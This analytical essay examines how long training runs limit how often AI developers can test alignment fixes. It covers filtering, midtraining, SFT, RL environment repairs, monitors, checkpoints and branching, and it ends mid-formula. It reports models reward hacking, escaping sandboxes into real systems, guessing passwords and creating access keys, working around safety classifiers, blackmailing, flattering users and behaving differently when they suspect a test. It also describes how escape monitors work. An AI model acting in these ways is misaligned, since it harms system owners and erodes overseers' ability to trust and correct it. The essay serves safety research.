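The best evidence of how companies use their compute is estimates of their spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on answering users' requests in 2024. To find how much of the R&D money went into released models, Epoch estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. It left out the preparatory experiments that developers call derisking runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the run length above and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

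The final runs came to about $500 million. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. The last column here gives the number of complete sets of final runs that each company's R&D compute budget could have paid for, calculated from the share of that spending that Denain and Wu attribute to final runs.

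| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Sets of final runs the budget could buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share falls to about 12%.

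These are also shares of money rather than of FLOP. Chips do less useful work during experiments because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's final runs used their chips twice as efficiently as its other research did, those runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP, which is still a small part of the total.

So OpenAI could have afforded to train its 2024 models several times over. But a run of 90 to 165 days, plus two months of overhead, allows only one or two sequential tests a year, so time limited a company of this size more than computation did.

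A similar comparison is possible for a 2026 model. Using Denain and Wu's cost formula with 40% of peak speed and $2 per H100-hour, repeating a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $140 million.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $110 million a day. A repeat of one of its typical 2026 models, with only an alignment fix changed, would therefore cost little more than a day's spending. (Most of those models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it might cost less.)

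The calculation is different for safety researchers, who would want such a repeat but have only a fraction of a company's compute. The PyTorchKR summary reports that safety research received 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the company was using the equivalent of somewhat over a million H100s at the end of 2025. If the figure was 1.2 million and half were used for R&D, a 6% share would have been about 36,000. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy all of these for about 81 days, leaving none for other safety work in that time.

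This is only a rough guide, because the chip count predates the 6% figure by more than half a year and the company has grown quickly. Anthropic also expects its allocation to change if developers agree to slow down together. Still, a safety team can be short of chips inside a company that has plenty. A clean repeat of a frontier run would require the company's leadership to treat it as part of making the product.

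Leaders have reasons to refuse to take chips away from experiments. Doing so would slow the development of the next model. The experiments use most of the R&D budget, and they make the final runs worth doing. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that a developer wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a long and expensive pretraining run.

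OpenAI's choices with GPT-5 also suggest that companies value time more than computation. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have scaled up the model's training further but was unwilling to take the extra time because of market pressure. A developer that won't delay a release to make the model more capable seems unlikely to delay it for a second test of an alignment fix unless the fault is serious.

### What parallel runs can and can't replace

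A company with spare chips but little time could train several versions of a model at once, each with a different fix. Sometimes this works as well as training them one after another and takes a fraction of the time.

Suppose a developer suspects that one of eight groups of documents causes a fault, and removing that group would cure it. It could train three models in parallel:

- model A without groups 1, 2, 3 and 4
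- model B without groups 1, 2, 5 and 6
- model C without groups 1, 3, 5 and 7

If A and C behave well but B does not, the cause must be group 3, the only group present in B but missing from both A and C. Each of the eight groups gives a different pattern of results. A sequential search that removes half of the remaining groups each time would also take three runs. Each run takes five months, three for training and two for overhead, so the sequential search takes 15 months, while running A, B and C in parallel takes 5.

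This works because the developer can list all the possible causes in advance. If all three models still misbehave, the cause could be group 8, which was in all of them, or something that wasn't on the list. Training more models at once wouldn't help find a cause nobody had thought of.

In Anthropic's work on blackmail, for example, the team added reasoning about values to its training transcripts after plain examples of good behavior had little effect. With enough chips, it could have tested both versions at once, but only if it had thought of the second one in advance.

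Some made-up numbers give an idea of what a sequence adds. Assume a developer's diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each fix based on it works 60% of the time; if it is wrong, none of them do. A single test then succeeds 30% of the time. Three fixes tested in parallel succeed with probability

0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 47%,

and even a hundred could not get above 50%, because they all depend on the same diagnosis. Two tests in sequence, with a fresh diagnosis after the first failure, succeed 51% of the time. The advantage disappears if the developer can come up with several independent diagnoses at the start and test a fix for each. It grows if a failed test gives good clues about the real cause.

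Order also matters when one fault hides another. For example, a model that ignores instructions on long tasks may never get far enough to show what it would do with access to sensitive files. The developer would have to fix the first problem before observing the second.

### Many changes in one run

When a developer tests a fix by including it in the next model, that model may also have a different design, more data, new RL tasks and other alignment fixes. If the model's behavior improves, the developer can't tell how much of the improvement came from the fix being tested.

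In the simplest case, where effects add up, the change in a model's rate of misbehavior is

new rate − old rate = effect 1 + effect 2 + … + effect k,

where k is the number of changes. Comparing the two models gives only the sum. Suppose the rate falls from 20% to 18%. The fix might have lowered it by 2 percentage points while nothing else mattered. Or it might have lowered it by 10 while the new RL tasks raised it by 8, in which case the fix works very well and the developer may be about to abandon it.

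If the effects of five changes simply add up, measuring each one takes at least six models, one for the starting point and one for each change. If the changes can strengthen or cancel each other, the developer may need to test all 32 combinations. Alignment fixes probably interact with other training, since later RL can weaken behaviors from earlier training. Two models trained on the same data in a different order won't misbehave at exactly the same rate, so a small difference between single runs may be due to chance.

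Anthropic's Science of Scaling team deals with a similar problem for capabilities. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* reports that the team's leader, Ted Moskovitz, told an audience that understanding these systems takes humility because there are always too many variables. Part of the team's job is to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a large run. Capabilities researchers can do much of this with small models. This is harder for a fault that appears only in large models, though researchers can isolate the effects of some fixes with less compute by branching from a shared checkpoint.

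The most direct solution to this problem is to train the new model twice in parallel, once with the fix and once without, and change nothing else. At the earlier price of $140 million, a company spending $40 billion a year on compute can afford the extra model, and the comparison takes no longer than the product run if there are enough chips for both. But it tests only one fix, or one bundle of fixes that the developer is willing to judge together.

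Developers don't always need to know which change fixed a model. If a new model passes good tests after five changes, its users are just as safe whether one change was responsible or all five. The cause matters when the model still misbehaves and the developer must choose what to try next, or when the developer wants to drop a fix that makes the model less useful. It also matters for the next model, because a design change might remove whatever was responsible for the improvement.

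Long runs make this problem worse. A developer with a dozen candidate fixes and room for eight runs in two years can test most of them one or two at a time. With room for only two runs, it has to put about six in each, and it learns very little about any of them from a disappointing result.

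## Which fixes need which part of training repeated

To test a fix, a developer has to repeat the stage of training that the fix changes and every stage after it, because each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Cleaning up the pretraining data therefore means repeating all of training, while a change to the RL tasks can be tested starting from the existing base model.

Olmo 3's training stages, for example, took about 56 days in all, according to its published calendar, and the later RL extension took 21 more. The table gives the time needed to retrain the model from each stage onwards, calculated here by assuming that every stage takes as long as it did the first time.

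| Where the fix enters | Retraining time | With the RL extension |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 56 days | 77 days |
| Midtraining | 11.5 days | 32.5 days |
| SFT | 9 days | 30 days |
| RL | 5 days | 26 days |

A pretraining fix takes eleven times as long to test as an RL fix without the extension, and three times as long with it. A long RL run slows the testing of every fix introduced before or during RL, so the growth of RL at the largest developers has probably narrowed the relative gap in testing time between pretraining fixes and RL fixes.

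### Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering means deleting documents before training starts. It is the slowest fix to test because developers cannot reliably remove a document's influence from a finished model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about dangerous biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first checked every document for terms on a blocklist. If a document contained at least two of them, a small AI classifier judged whether it was about the unwanted subject. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

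Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. Changing the filter therefore takes little computation, but a developer that gets the filter wrong loses time because it has to train the model again.

The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The team tested how durable the gap in their knowledge was by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 updates and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning. Safeguards that other developers had added after pretraining usually failed within several hundred updates.

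This is strong evidence that filtering has deeper effects than later training, although the attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Even with filtering, the models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool.

O'Brien and colleagues did not test their filter at frontier scale. By the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, each model took

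6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP,

or less than a four-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The study is also about knowledge, which comes from a fairly recognizable set of documents. A habit such as deceiving users might come from documents that no keyword list would catch.

### Adding documents about AI behavior

A developer can also add text to the training data rather than remove it. Tice and colleagues compared the two approaches on models with 6.9 billion weights. They wrote 4,174 test questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI two actions. One was the action its developer would want, and the other was misaligned but useful to the AI, such as avoiding a shutdown.

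They then used other AI models to write about 11 billion tokens of articles, stories and lecture notes in which AIs faced similar situations. The AIs chose well in some documents and badly in others. The table gives the share of questions on which each base model chose the misaligned action. The last column covers questions that had no matching documents.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
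|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it didn't require a new pretraining run. When the team added these examples only during midtraining, the last tenth of base-model training, the models still got most of the benefit. If midtraining is also a tenth of a 29-day frontier run, a developer could repeat it in about three days before post-training.

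A fix that supplied one percent of the text in a midtraining stage of 2 trillion tokens would need 20 billion tokens, nearly twice what Tice and colleagues produced for their whole study. But AI models can write this text while other work continues.

The benefit lasted through SFT and preference tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

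The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. A developer that had tested only the base models would have ranked these two in the wrong order, so testing a pretraining fix properly means repeating the later stages too.

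No one has published a test of the method at frontier scale, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect there. The study used multiple-choice questions, but the faults that worry developers most appear when a model works on its own for hours. Its post-training also included no RL, which now makes up most of the later training at large developers. The extra documents lowered average scores on seven capability tests by up to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues consider this drop minimal, but a company competing for the top of a benchmark might not.

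### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT is quick. In the same study, it used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used to train the base model. But testing a change to the SFT data takes longer, because RL can weaken what SFT taught. The developer has to repeat RL before it knows how the finished model will behave.

Anthropic's fix for blackmail, described earlier, is the best documented of this kind. The blackmail came mostly from a gap in the safety training, and better example responses nearly closed that gap. Anthropic tested this mainly on small and mid-sized models, whose exact sizes it does not publish.

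Results from Tice and colleagues fit with this. Their SFT data contained 150,000 safety examples and their preference data another 26,000, yet the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action on about a third of the questions. The safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users, while the questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch makes it hard to compare their method with ordinary safety training. In both cases, safety training did little for situations it didn't cover, which a developer can correct with better examples and without new pretraining.

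### Changing the tasks or scoring in RL

RL creates its own faults. If a model can get a high score by cheating, which developers call reward hacking, training makes it more likely to cheat. Each task, together with its software and scoring, is called an RL environment, and the usual remedy for reward hacking is to repair or remove the environments that allow it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fix made during a frontier training run. In February 2026, during RL for Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding more and more disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had learned these behaviors, changed the environments and resumed training.

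The repair took three days of training plus the time to change the environments. If the RL run lasted one to three months, as estimated earlier for large developers, three days was between 3% and 10% of the run. The repair was this short because the problem was caught early. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025, Anthropic didn't detect a tendency to reward hack until late in training, when going back to before the problem would have meant repeating most of the run.

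Preventing such faults took longer than repairing this one. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, partly because a person had to judge every one that its automated review flagged. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and returned those to use only after repairing them. More computing power would not have sped up this work much.

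To study the effects of bad training environments, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model, one of its larger sizes, on 80 real environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring and to give advice on biological weapons if a grader seemed to reward this. Both the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less.

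That comparison isolates the cause well, because the two versions differed only in their RL training. It is weaker evidence about how to fix the problem. Anthropic thinks its spring cleanup is a major reason its released models behave better, but it has not published a comparison with a frontier model trained on the old mix of environments. The company does report that adding RL environments designed to teach good behavior can substantially reduce reward hacking.

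### Changes made after training

OpenAI made the best-known quick repair in April 2025, after releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), late on Sunday night the company changed GPT-4o's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours. GPT-4o was a frontier model of undisclosed size, so OpenAI made this repair at full scale, in under a week and with no training.

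The rollback was possible because OpenAI had a recent version without the fault, but it also removed any improvements in the update. For a lasting repair, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* proposed changes to the company's core training techniques and prompts. Changing the training meant more post-training, which OpenAI was already repeating often. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI had released five major updates, about one every ten weeks, each with new post-training.

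The cause of the fault was hard to find because the run combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy down.

More training runs would not have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's update. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. The problem became obvious after two days of ordinary use. A fault that appears once in a million conversations, or only when a model has access to something valuable, could take much longer to show up.

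Monitors are another kind of fix that doesn't change the weights. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. After these incidents, the company built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment, and it was in use within about a month. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar monitor for RL needed more care, because a model in training can learn to evade anything that stops it from earning reward. Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks while it built one.

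### One fault in three versions of Claude Mythos

AI agents usually work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Some models will go outside the sandbox if that helps them finish a task. The July incidents involved this fault, which can be traced across several frontier models.

Anthropic knew about the general problem when it released Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. In the launch announcement, it described the model's overall level of misaligned behavior as low, similar to Claude Opus 4.8's. But in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. It also reported that the model's internal activity indicated it recognized these actions as transgressions while taking them.

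Anthropic built a test called Siren to measure the fault. It gives a model routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside them that would help (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for more than 1,700 Siren scenarios and more than 1,800 in a separate escape test. "Misaligned use" means using outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

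| Model | Date | Used outside material (escape test) | Misaligned use (Siren) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | Not given | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 3.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

The September date is the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which also raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents. In Siren, misaligned use roughly halved in the first 12 weeks and then fell by a factor of at least eight in the next 10. Chance can't explain a change of this size, since 39% in the escape test is about 700 scenarios and 3.1% is fewer than 60.

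According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Anthropic has not fully worked out why its newer models improved. Its researchers think that supervised training data and RL environments that teach respect for boundaries, both part of post-training, may have contributed.

Anthropic has not disclosed whether Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 involved new pretraining. It calls the models upgrades in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful difference between the training section of the new system card and those of earlier ones. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic kept the training data and methods secret even for Mythos 5.

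The dates make it unlikely, but not impossible, that Anthropic trained Mythos 5.2 from scratch. The model was released 102 days after Anthropic disclosed the incidents. One month of pretraining and two of RL would have left less than two weeks to diagnose the fault, and design and test a fix. However, a developer may already have a new base model in progress, and Anthropic had known about recklessness before July. Two other models released that autumn had similarly low rates in the escape test, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Applying the same new post-training data to all three models would explain this, but so would a shared change to their pretraining data.

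The newest models still reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of Siren scenarios, but they rarely misused what they found there.

Changing the prompt greatly reduced this without any retraining. Naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules, such as stopping to report when a task needs something the model was not given, made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. Anthropic also tried giving the models a tool for reporting weaknesses and a monitor that checks each action before it runs. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models tested. In Mythos 5, the worst of them, 杨 reports that it fell to 0.1%.

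In this test, instructions and monitoring helped Mythos 5 more than five months of new versions helped its successors. But such measures only work where somebody has thought to apply them. In the July incidents, part of the problem was the prompt, which falsely stated that the model had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real. The company now advises testers to write such limits as instructions instead of as facts about the environment.

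### When a model suspects a test

All these measurements depend on the model behaving in tests as it would in real use. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

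Suspicion could produce an apparent improvement by itself. If a model suspects a test in a share s of scenarios, then

measured rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious).

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 31% of the time when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 20% of scenarios, the measured rate is about 25%. If a later version is suspicious in 90% of them, the measured rate is 3.1%, even though it would behave just as badly in real use. (These numbers are made up, apart from the 3.1%.)

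The bias can also go the other way, because a model that considers an attack harmless in a simulation may behave worse in a test than in real use. When Anthropic replayed one of the incidents as a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates the company called concerning. Before every harmful action, they had stated that the environment was simulated. A model that reasons this way may also do real damage if it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one, which is roughly what happened in July.

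So the model's greater suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence that Mythos 5.2 is safer, though the improvement may still be real. Discarding transcripts in which the model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always say so when it was aware of being tested. This problem limits fixes at every stage of training, because even a developer that can retrain its model every week gains little if it can't tell whether the new version is better or just more suspicious.

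### Which length limits which fix

The formula from the previous section gives a rough number of tests for each class of fix. The table assumes a 24-month window, two months of overhead per test, one month of pretraining (including three days of midtraining), three days of SFT, and two months of RL. Each of the last two columns changes one assumption.

| Fix | What the developer repeats | Tests in 24 months | If pretraining takes 3 months | If RL takes 1 week |
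|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Everything | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Adding documents in midtraining | Midtraining, SFT and RL | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Changing SFT data | SFT and RL | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Changing RL tasks or scoring | RL | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Prompts and monitors | Nothing | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The length of pretraining limits the testing only of filtering and other changes that must be in place from the first day of pretraining. The length of RL limits the testing of filtering, midtraining, SFT and RL fixes. Testing prompts and monitors doesn't depend on either length.

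These counts are for complete repeats. A developer that catches an RL fault within days, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can try several repairs within one run. A developer that adds a little fine-tuning to a finished model doesn't have to repeat RL at all, but the patch may be superficial.

### Whether the slowest fixes matter most

Few kinds of fix need pretraining repeated, but those few might be the important ones. One reason is that later training often leaves a model's abilities in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that are still there, and that a little more fine-tuning can bring them back. Tice and colleagues cite similar work on behavior, in which models resisted further training and drifted back towards tendencies from pretraining.

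A second reason is that post-training can cover only a limited set of situations. If very capable AI systems encounter many situations that nobody anticipated, their behavior could depend heavily on pretraining.

Siren offers some support for this view. The newest Claude models had mostly stopped misusing outside material but still went outside the sandbox in up to a third of scenarios, which could mean that post-training had hidden an old habit. But much of the behavior seems to come from following instructions too eagerly. Faisal reports that in five of the six models, the rate of going outside the sandbox fell by 23 to 26 percentage points when the prompt no longer gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly.

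Later stages of training have already repaired many faults, which counts against both arguments. Changes to SFT data nearly eliminated blackmail in Anthropic's tests, new RL environments got rid of the notes to an imaginary reviewer, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. Midtraining gave most of the benefit of changing the whole pretraining dataset. Later fixes can also cover gaps that filtering leaves. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped when dangerous information appeared in the prompt, where filtering did not help. Neither method withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the information, even when the two methods were combined.

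The strongest evidence for deep fixes also comes from tests against hostile fine-tuning, which closed developers mostly don't face. Resistance to 10,000 updates of it matters a great deal for an open-weight model that anyone can modify. Anthropic and OpenAI control who trains their models, so they mainly need a fix to survive their own later training. Tice and colleagues showed that a fix can survive SFT and preference tuning, but nobody has published the equivalent experiment with months of RL on a frontier model.

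The record of successful late repairs is also biased, because it includes only faults that developers detected. If post-training had only taught a model to hide a fault during tests, the results would look much like a successful repair. The case for changing pretraining to address dangerous knowledge is already good. The case for changing it to address bad conduct depends on whether faults that seem fixed return in situations unlike the tests, which is harder to find out as models become more aware of being tested.

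## What checkpoints, branches and smaller models can show

Developers can learn something about a fix without repeating a whole training run. They can test checkpoints during the run, restart from a checkpoint with the fix included, or try the fix on smaller models. These tests can take days or weeks instead of months, but each leaves out part of what a full-scale test would cover.

### Testing a model during training

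A developer can copy a checkpoint's weights and test the copy on other chips without delaying the training run. How much the developer learns from the test depends on how far training has progressed.

Partway through pretraining, a model can only continue documents. The developer can measure its loss, its knowledge of a dangerous subject, or which of two actions it prefers in a written scenario, as Tice and colleagues did with their base models. The developer can't learn much about how the model would behave over hundreds of turns with software tools, because it can't do such tasks yet. Early results can also mislead. In the same study, the base model that behaved worst behaved better than one of the others after post-training. A short round of post-training on the checkpoint gives a better preview, though it won't reveal habits that take weeks of RL to develop.

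Checkpoints from post-training are more informative. Anthropic has reported alignment tests on them since 2025, when it first included a detailed alignment assessment in a system card, the one for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Staff ran the tests throughout fine-tuning, and the company reported that none of the checkpoints it tested showed significant signs of systematic deception or of deliberately hiding abilities (quoted in Gruber, 2025).

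According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception and sabotage, advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Opus 4. Anthropic thought this was largely because the version obeyed harmful system prompts too readily. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic's examples. When the system prompt described the model as a dark web shopping assistant, it would order fentanyl and stolen identity information, and it made extensive attempts to find weapons-grade nuclear material.

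While looking for the cause, Anthropic's staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They didn't think this was the whole explanation, and reducing the problem took several changes to the alignment fine-tuning. None of this required new pretraining. If Anthropic had tested only the finished model, it would have found the missing dataset later and had less time to fix the problem.

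It is less clear what happened to the scheming that Apollo saw. A commenter in the forum thread *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* thought it strange that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final model. Repeating the tests would have shown whether the scheming disappeared along with the excessive obedience or had a separate cause.

Later system cards compare more versions of a model. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested several checkpoints with safety training, several "helpful-only" ones without it, and the final candidate. Comparing the first two groups gives some idea of what safety training does to a full-size model, without requiring another pretraining run.

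The September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 has the most detail on how behavior changes during RL. Anthropic used another AI model to search RL transcripts for "grader awareness", meaning that Mythos 5.1 reasoned about how its work would be scored when the prompt hadn't mentioned scoring. In long coding tasks, most transcripts already showed this at the start of RL, and the rate barely changed afterwards. The rate of successful cheating was also roughly stable, at about 0.06% of attempts in a large group of coding environments. For faults like these, an early RL checkpoint is nearly as useful as the final model.

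Other faults, such as Mythos Preview's notes to an imaginary reviewer, develop during RL. A model that behaves well in the first week of RL may still learn to cheat in the sixth, so a bad result from an early checkpoint is more informative than a good one.

A developer may find a fault early in a run and still not fix it until later runs. Fairly early in the training of Mythos 5.1, staff reading transcripts noticed computer-use tasks that opened on a login screen but supplied no valid password. The model could earn reward by guessing common passwords or, in extreme cases, by creating new access keys. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments and found that around half either encouraged hacking or left an opening for it. It removed them from future runs but not from the current one. In a test built to measure this behavior, Mythos 5.1 tried to guess login details every time,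 as did all of Anthropic's other released models. Mythos 5.1 went further in about 20% of attempts.

Rare faults are hard to find at any stage. The main automated audit of Mythos 5.1 had about 4,100 sessions, so a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 sessions had only about a one-in-three chance of appearing. Developers can look for such behavior by using late checkpoints for real work. During an outage of a safety classifier at Anthropic, a near-final checkpoint wrote a script that would run any command added to a text file, which would have let it work around future outages. Anthropic caught this by monitoring internal use, and found that the model worked around safety classifiers in less than 0.01% of its responses.

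### Restarting from a checkpoint

A branch is a shorter training run that starts from a checkpoint of a longer one. Suppose a run takes 100 days and the developer wants to add a fix from day 80. It loads the day-80 checkpoint, changes the training data and trains for the remaining 20 days. It then compares the resulting model with the one from the original run, which had no fix. Both models share the first 80 days of training, so a difference between them comes from the fix or from chance.

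The branch takes a fifth of the time, but it cannot show what the fix would have done in the first 80 days. If the fix is to remove a group of documents spread evenly through the training data, the model has already been trained on four fifths of them by day 80.

The table shows this trade-off for different starting points. The number of tests comes from the earlier formula, assuming two months of overhead per test and no other training to repeat.

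| Where the branch starts | Training time | Part of the run without the fix | Tests in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 (a new run) | 100 days | None | 4 |
| Day 40 | 60 days | 40% | 6 |
| Day 60 | 40 days | 60% | 7 |
| Day 80 | 20 days | 80% | 9 |
| Day 90 | 10 days | 90% | 10 |

A branch saves a smaller share of the time if the developer also has to repeat post-training. If the 100 days are all pretraining and post-training takes another 60, testing the fix takes 80 days from the day-80 checkpoint and 160 days from the start.

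A branch that fails is harder to interpret than one that succeeds. If the branched model behaves well and keeps its abilities, the developer can release it and may never need to know what the fix would have done from day 0. If the model still misbehaves, the fix may be useless, or it may have come too late. A second branch from day 40 could help distinguish these explanations. If misbehavior falls from 20% to 17% when the fix is added on day 80, but to 11% when it is added on day 40, an even earlier start is probably worth trying.

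How well branching works also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Many developers lower the rate gradually over the whole run, often along a cosine curve:

rate = peak rate × ½ × (1 + cos(π × share of the run completed))

On this schedule, the learning rate has fallen to about 10% of its peak by day 80 of 100. The sum of the rates over the whole run roughly measures how much the weights can move, and the last 20 days account for only 1.3% of that total. A fix introduced on day 80 therefore has little chance to change the model. The developer could raise the rate again, but that disturbs what the model has already learned, and the original run is no longer a fair comparison.

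The alternative is to hold the learning rate steady for most of the run and lower it only at the end. If it stays at the peak until day 80 and then falls in a straight line to zero, the last 20 days account for 11% of the total, more than eight times as much as with the cosine curve. (These shares are calculated here. They ignore the short warm-up at the start of a run, and they don't measure influence exactly, because text that a model reads late has less training after it to overwrite its effects.)

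A steady learning rate also lets the developer branch from any checkpoint before day 80 without a sudden change in the rate. Lowering the rate usually improves a model noticeably, so a checkpoint from the steady period performs worse than a finished model would. To get a fair preview on day 40, the developer can copy the checkpoint, lower the copy's learning rate over 10 days and test the result while the main run continues. Under a cosine schedule, the developer has to choose the length of the run in advance, and the learning rate has been only partly lowered by day 40.

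Branching is easier in RL, where developers already go back to earlier checkpoints when something goes wrong. Anthropic's three-day rewind of Mythos Preview was a branch. Some proposals would further reduce the compute such tests need. *V and V takes on pacing the frontier* suggests splitting training runs into phases to catch problems earlier, with shortcuts for the checks in between. One shortcut is LoRA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones that the developer can remove if the fix fails. Another is to give the model a file of written instructions instead of training it.

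These shortcuts test whether a model can be made to behave better, which is easier than making the improvement last through the rest of training. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a study of automating alignment post-training with AI, reports early positive results but acknowledges that the researchers did not test whether the gains would last through extensive RL on other tasks. A branch that ends before the main RL run also leaves this untested.

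### Retrying until the audits pass

Samuel Bowman's Anthropic essay *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes an alignment strategy centered on branching, in which developers restart fine-tuning from an earlier checkpoint after a failed audit. To find the cause of the failure, they would read RL logs, search the training data, run the same test on a series of checkpoints or do small new experiments. They would repeat this process if warning signs appeared after release. As an early example, Bowman cites tests on partially trained versions of Claude 3.7 that revealed reward hacking on coding tasks. Anthropic reduced the reward hacking but could not eliminate it.

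Bowman hopes that a model of roughly human ability couldn't get past half a dozen largely independent audits, though he doesn't expect any single audit to be reliable. He acknowledges that retrying until a model passes can also select for faults that the audits miss.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each attempt produces an aligned model with probability p, aligned models always pass, and a misaligned model passes every audit with probability m. The chance that a model that passes is misaligned is then

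(1 − p) × m ÷ [(1 − p) × m + p].

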